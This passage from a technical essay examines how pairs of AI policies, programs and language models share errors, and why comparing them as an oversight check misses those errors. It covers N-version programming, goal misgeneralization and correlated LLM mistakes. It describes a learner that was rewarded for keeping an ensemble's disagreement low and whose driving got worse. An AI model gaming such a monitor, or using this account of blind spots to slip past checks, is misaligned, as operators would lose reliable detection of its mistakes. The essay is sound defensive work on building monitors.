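| Both are wrong and nobody gets a call | 0.25% | 3% |
| Share of the primary policy's mistakes caught | 95% | 40% |

The second pair calls the operator less than half as often as the first but lets through twelve times as many mistakes, so a company that counted only calls would think the second pair was better.

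When two equally accurate policies choose between two options, they disagree at a rate of 2(e − c), where e is each policy's error rate and c is the rate at which both are wrong. An engineer who knows e from labelled recordings can find c by counting disagreements. With more than two options, two wrong policies may choose different actions, which triggers a call to the operator. Only identical mistakes go undetected, such as the wrong labels that both ImageNet classifiers gave to 10.7% of the images.

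### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an early system much like disagreement-based escalation, in which two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats of the Airbus A310. If their outputs differed by more than a threshold, the system disconnected after a set delay, and the crew could land safely with backup procedures.

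The case for such systems depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. To test this, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification and told them not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After the programs passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

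Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But on some tests, eight programs failed together. If each program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, which is more than any of them did, we would expect only about 0.0002 such tests in a million. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

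Most of the faulty programs made errors when checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle through all three points instead of the smallest circle containing them. When the points lie almost in a line, the first circle can be enormous, while the second is only as wide as the distance between the outer points. Different agents made this mistake in different languages. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. If the wrong outputs within each of those pairs also matched, comparing the two programs would have caught none of the failures.

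Majority votes among three programs failed less often than single programs, averaging 131 failures compared with 387. However, one very poor program caused 56% of the single-program failures, and two better programs can outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

### Why separate work leads to shared errors

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how failures can coincide without any contact between the programmers. For each input x, let d(x) be its difficulty, the share of all programs people might have written that would fail on it. If two programs are random draws from this population, both fail on x with probability d(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

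P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d).

If the two policies failed independently, the rate at which both fail would be the square of the mean difficulty, where an input's difficulty is the probability that a policy fails on it. The actual rate is that square plus the variance of the difficulty, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

The second pair of policies in the table above fits this formula. Suppose that at one doorway in twelve, 60% of the policies that training could produce err, and that at the other doorways none do. Each policy then errs at 0.6/12 = 5% of doorways, and both err at 0.36/12 = 3%. Of that 3%, 0.25 percentage points come from the square of the mean error rate and 2.75 from the variance in error rate across doorways.

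The theory may suit trained networks better than programmers. Eckhardt and Lee had to imagine a population of programmers, but repeated training runs with new random starts produce actual random draws from a population of policies.

Disagreement is least likely to reveal the mistakes that both policies almost always make. If each policy independently chooses the wrong one of two options with probability d, they disagree with probability 2d(1 − d), which is highest when d is 0.5. At d = 0.95, the primary policy is almost always wrong, but the robot calls the operator only 9.5% of the time, the same rate as at d = 0.05, where the primary policy is almost always right.

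The formula is hard to use for prediction. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that engineers can rarely estimate the quantities it requires. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that using diverse programs improves reliability, but no agreement on how much.

### Shared wrong answers among language models

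*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For pairs drawn from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had been chosen at random. For pairs drawn from 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Having the same developer raised the rate by only two to seven percentage points, so models from different companies also shared many errors.

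Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. For 38 models on ten benchmarks, they estimated how many wrong answers each pair would share by chance, given the two models' error rates and how often the other models chose each wrong answer. On average, the pairs shared more wrong answers than this estimate.

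Several results suggest that stronger models make more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that on Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same answer on about 60% of the questions that both get wrong. The figure is about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Agreement beyond what accuracy alone would produce still rose with accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. Some of it may come from errors in the answer keys, since two good models would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

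Stronger models may still make fewer undetected errors overall. Take two invented pairs:

| | Weaker pair | Stronger pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 20% | 10% |
| Both are wrong | 10% | 6% |
| Matching answers when both are wrong | 50% | 70% |
| Undetected errors | 5% | 4.2% |
| Share of the primary model's errors undetected | 25% | 42% |

The stronger pair is safer, but comparing its answers catches a smaller share of the primary model's mistakes. A detection rate measured with last year's models may therefore overstate the rate for this year's.

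The trend does not hold for every pair. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks, compared with an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of a Claude and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Surprising events account for some of this correlation, because every forecaster tends to get them wrong. Such events affect human forecasters too, though, and their errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Engineers therefore need to measure shared errors on their own task, with the exact models they plan to use.

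Adding more models doesn't remove the errors that all of them share. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.3%.

Pairwise figures can't determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose three policies face four equally common doorways, and compare two arrangements:

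| Doorway | Policies that err, first arrangement | Policies that err, second arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| B | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 and 3 |
| D | 3 | 2 and 3 |

In both arrangements, each policy fails at two doorways and each pair fails together at one, so the pairwise figures are identical. But all three policies fail together a quarter of the time in the first arrangement and never in the second. An engineer with three or more policies therefore has to count directly how often they all fail together.

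### Learning the same wrong goal

Two policies can also share an error because their training rewarded it. A policy may learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) states that this can happen only if the training environment lacks variety or some other goal goes along with the intended one throughout training.

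The video game CoinRun is a standard example. In the training levels, the coin is always at the far right, and agents learn to run right. When the coin is somewhere else, they jump over it and keep running to the wall.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help from an expert that had trained with the coin in random places. They tested five triggers based on the agent's own action probabilities. All five improved the results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall, when it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because some requests came early enough to help.

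This experiment measured one agent's uncertainty, not disagreement between two agents. But a second agent trained on the same levels would have had the same incentive to run right, so the two would probably have agreed as they passed the coin.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another case, in which an agent had to visit several places in the right order. In training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow that partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the places in the worst possible order. Two agents trained with the helpful partner might both follow the bad one without ever disagreeing.

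The delivery robot could make a similar mistake. If the customer's door was at the end of the path in every recording, both policies might learn to drive to the end of the path. At a house with its front door halfway along and a garage at the end, both would deliver the parcel to the garage.

### Why networks can agree far from their data

In the example of the narrow gaps, the recordings fitted any cut-off between 60 and 90 cm, and separately trained policies learned different ones. The CoinRun levels also fitted two rules, "go to the coin" and "run right", but running right is easier to learn than finding a small coin on the screen, so nearly every policy learns that rule. Disagreement reveals missing knowledge only if the policies learn different rules that fit the data. Keller and colleagues note that in practice, ensemble members often converge to similar functions.

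Networks of the same type also tend to extend trends in the same way. Suppose a robot needs v²/2 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s, and the recordings include speeds only up to 2 m/s. Above that speed, a network built from linear pieces will continue its last piece in a straight line. At 4 m/s, it might start braking about 6 m before an obstacle, but the robot needs 8 m. A second network might start braking at 5.9 m or 6.1 m, so the two would agree closely and both would hit the obstacle.

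Both policies may also make the same mistake because a network may not represent a distinction that never mattered in training. If no recording contained a closed glass door, neither policy was taught to tell one from an open passage, and both may drive into it. Shared training targets can also remove differences between networks, as they did for the critics that estimate Q-values. Inputs built to mislead one model often mislead others.

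In an experiment with a simulated racing car, an ensemble of policies often failed to flag bad driving. Petrazzini and Antonelo (2026), in *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies*, trained the ensemble's five policies on resampled demonstrations. They then gave a separate learner a reward of +1 at every step where the ensemble's variance stayed below the 98th percentile of its variance on the demonstrations, and −1 otherwise. When the learner chose its actions from a Beta distribution, which keeps every action within the car's limits, the variance often stayed below this threshold even when the learner was driving badly or had left the track.

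The formula for the score may be partly responsible. The score was the ensemble's variance in the direction of the learner's action, multiplied by the square of the action's size. If the learner steers at 0.2 instead of 1, the same disagreement counts for only 1/25 as much. An alarm should therefore leave out the action's size. The researchers also trained each version only once, so another run might have gone differently.

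The experiment shows a risk for companies that train their primary policy to avoid disagreement in order to reduce calls. The best learner averaged 802 points at its peak, but only 218 after further training with the same reward. Larger ensembles did not prevent the decline. The cause is uncertain, but rewarding the learner for staying where the ensemble agrees did not guarantee good driving.

### Using different data, sensors or architectures

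*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, by Littlewood and Miller (1989), extended Eckhardt and Lee's theory to programs developed by different methods. If the methods have difficulties d₁ and d₂, then

P(both fail) = E[d₁] E[d₂] + Cov(d₁, d₂).

The covariance replaces the variance and can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Suppose a camera policy and a laser policy each have a 60% chance of error at one doorway in twelve and make no mistakes elsewhere. How often both are wrong at once depends on how many of the hard doorways they share.

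| Hard doorways in common | Both wrong | Robot calls |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3% | 4% |
| Half | 1.5% | 7% |
| None | 0% | 10% |

If the two sensors share no difficulties, comparing the policies catches every mistake, which is more than it would catch if their mistakes were independent. This requires a rangefinder on every robot and more than doubles the number of calls to the operator. Only measurements can show how much the difficulties of real sensors overlap. A second sensor also doesn't help if both policies learned to drive to the end of the path.

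For AI-written programs, using different models helps more than changing the prompt or the programming language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%.

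Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. In Chen's tests of 15 leading models on a mix of questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that even using Mamba, an unusual architecture, may not make errors much more diverse.

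Tieman and Markou offer a way to choose a second model without graded answers. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. For each pair of models, they measured how much space was saved by compressing the answers together instead of separately, and corrected for how often each character appeared. The more similar the answers' structure, the more space this saves. The pairs that differed most by this measure had 48% fewer excess shared errors on the ten benchmarks than the most similar pairs. Differences in the answers' meaning were almost unrelated to excess shared errors. The overall correlation for structure was modest, and the study did not test whether choosing models this way makes a combined system safer.

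New training data can target a known cause of shared errors. Recordings of houses whose doors are halfway along the path would teach a second policy that the end of the path is not always the goal. But a company with these recordings could also use them to retrain the primary policy, which would prevent the mistake instead of detecting it. Keeping the data for the second policy makes most sense when somebody else built the primary policy and the company can't retrain it.

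### Rewarding difference during training

Engineers can also train the second policy to match the demonstrations while differing from the primary policy elsewhere. It would minimise

error on the demonstrations − λ × disagreement on unlabelled recordings,

where λ sets the value of disagreement. The unlabelled recordings should show unfamiliar situations, but nobody has to provide the right action for them. In CoinRun, levels with the coin in new places might push the second agent away from running right, and going to the coin is another rule that fits the training levels.

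However, the second agent could earn the same reward by jumping where the first one walks, disagreeing at every step without learning anything about the coin. If λ is large enough to force disagreement in every unfamiliar situation, the second policy becomes an inefficient detector of unfamiliar inputs. If λ is too small, the shared error remains. Somebody also has to collect recordings that show the relevant difference, which is difficult for dangers that nobody has foreseen.

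The closest evidence comes from the simulated truck and lunar lander experiments. The truck's fixed random networks kept its critics' estimates different where there was little data, and the lander's validators were picked because they disagreed with the base policy. Neither experiment trained policies to differ from each other and then counted the errors they still shared, so the case for this remedy rests mostly on theory.

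### A separate check for unfamiliar inputs

A robot can call the operator when its input is unlike the training data, even if the policies agree. Keller and colleagues' coverage score checks for such inputs using a single policy's embeddings. It takes little compute, but it causes calls in unusual situations that the robot could have handled.

The check must be able to detect the relevant difference. Trinh and colleagues tried an anomaly detector on the CoinRun screen and on the agent's internal representation. Using the screen worked barely better than using the agent's action probabilities, perhaps because the coin covers so few pixels. Using the internal representation worked about as well as asking for help at random. The detector's requests had no apparent connection with the coin.

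Two further rules for requesting help, trained on the test levels to measure how much improvement was possible, did far better than the earlier methods. Their behaviour suggested why those methods had failed. The rule that received the screen asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The rule that received only the agent's internal representation asked more often when the coin was absent, and mostly near ledges. The agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin, because running right was enough to earn the reward. A check based on a policy's internal representation can therefore miss features that the policy never learned to represent.

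A check on the raw input avoids that problem but may miss unfamiliar combinations of familiar things. For example, the agent had encountered coins and the middle parts of levels in training, but never a coin in the middle. Keller and colleagues found in experiments that separate scores for each camera and for the instruction detected unfamiliar inputs, while scores computed after the network had combined the inputs could detect unfamiliar combinations of familiar inputs.

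Neither kind of score can detect mistakes in familiar situations. The inputs that exposed the circle mistake were ordinary random tests, unusual only in how many programs got them wrong.

### Reviewing a sample of agreements

A company can estimate its rate of shared errors by having people review some decisions where the policies agreed. The reviewers should choose an action before they learn what the policies chose, so that the policies' agreement doesn't influence them.

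If both policies are wrong in 3% of the cases where they agree, a random sample of 100 such cases has only about a 5% chance of containing no mistakes. A clean sample of 100 is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 3%. To show with the same confidence that the error rate is below 0.25%, the company would need about 1,200 reviews without a mistake.

At one minute each, 1,200 reviews take 20 hours, which is little work compared with building a second policy. But the result applies only to conditions like those in the sample, so the company can't use reviews from a dry summer to estimate how often both policies will be wrong in snow. It also has to repeat the reviews whenever it retrains either policy, because the new pair may share different errors.
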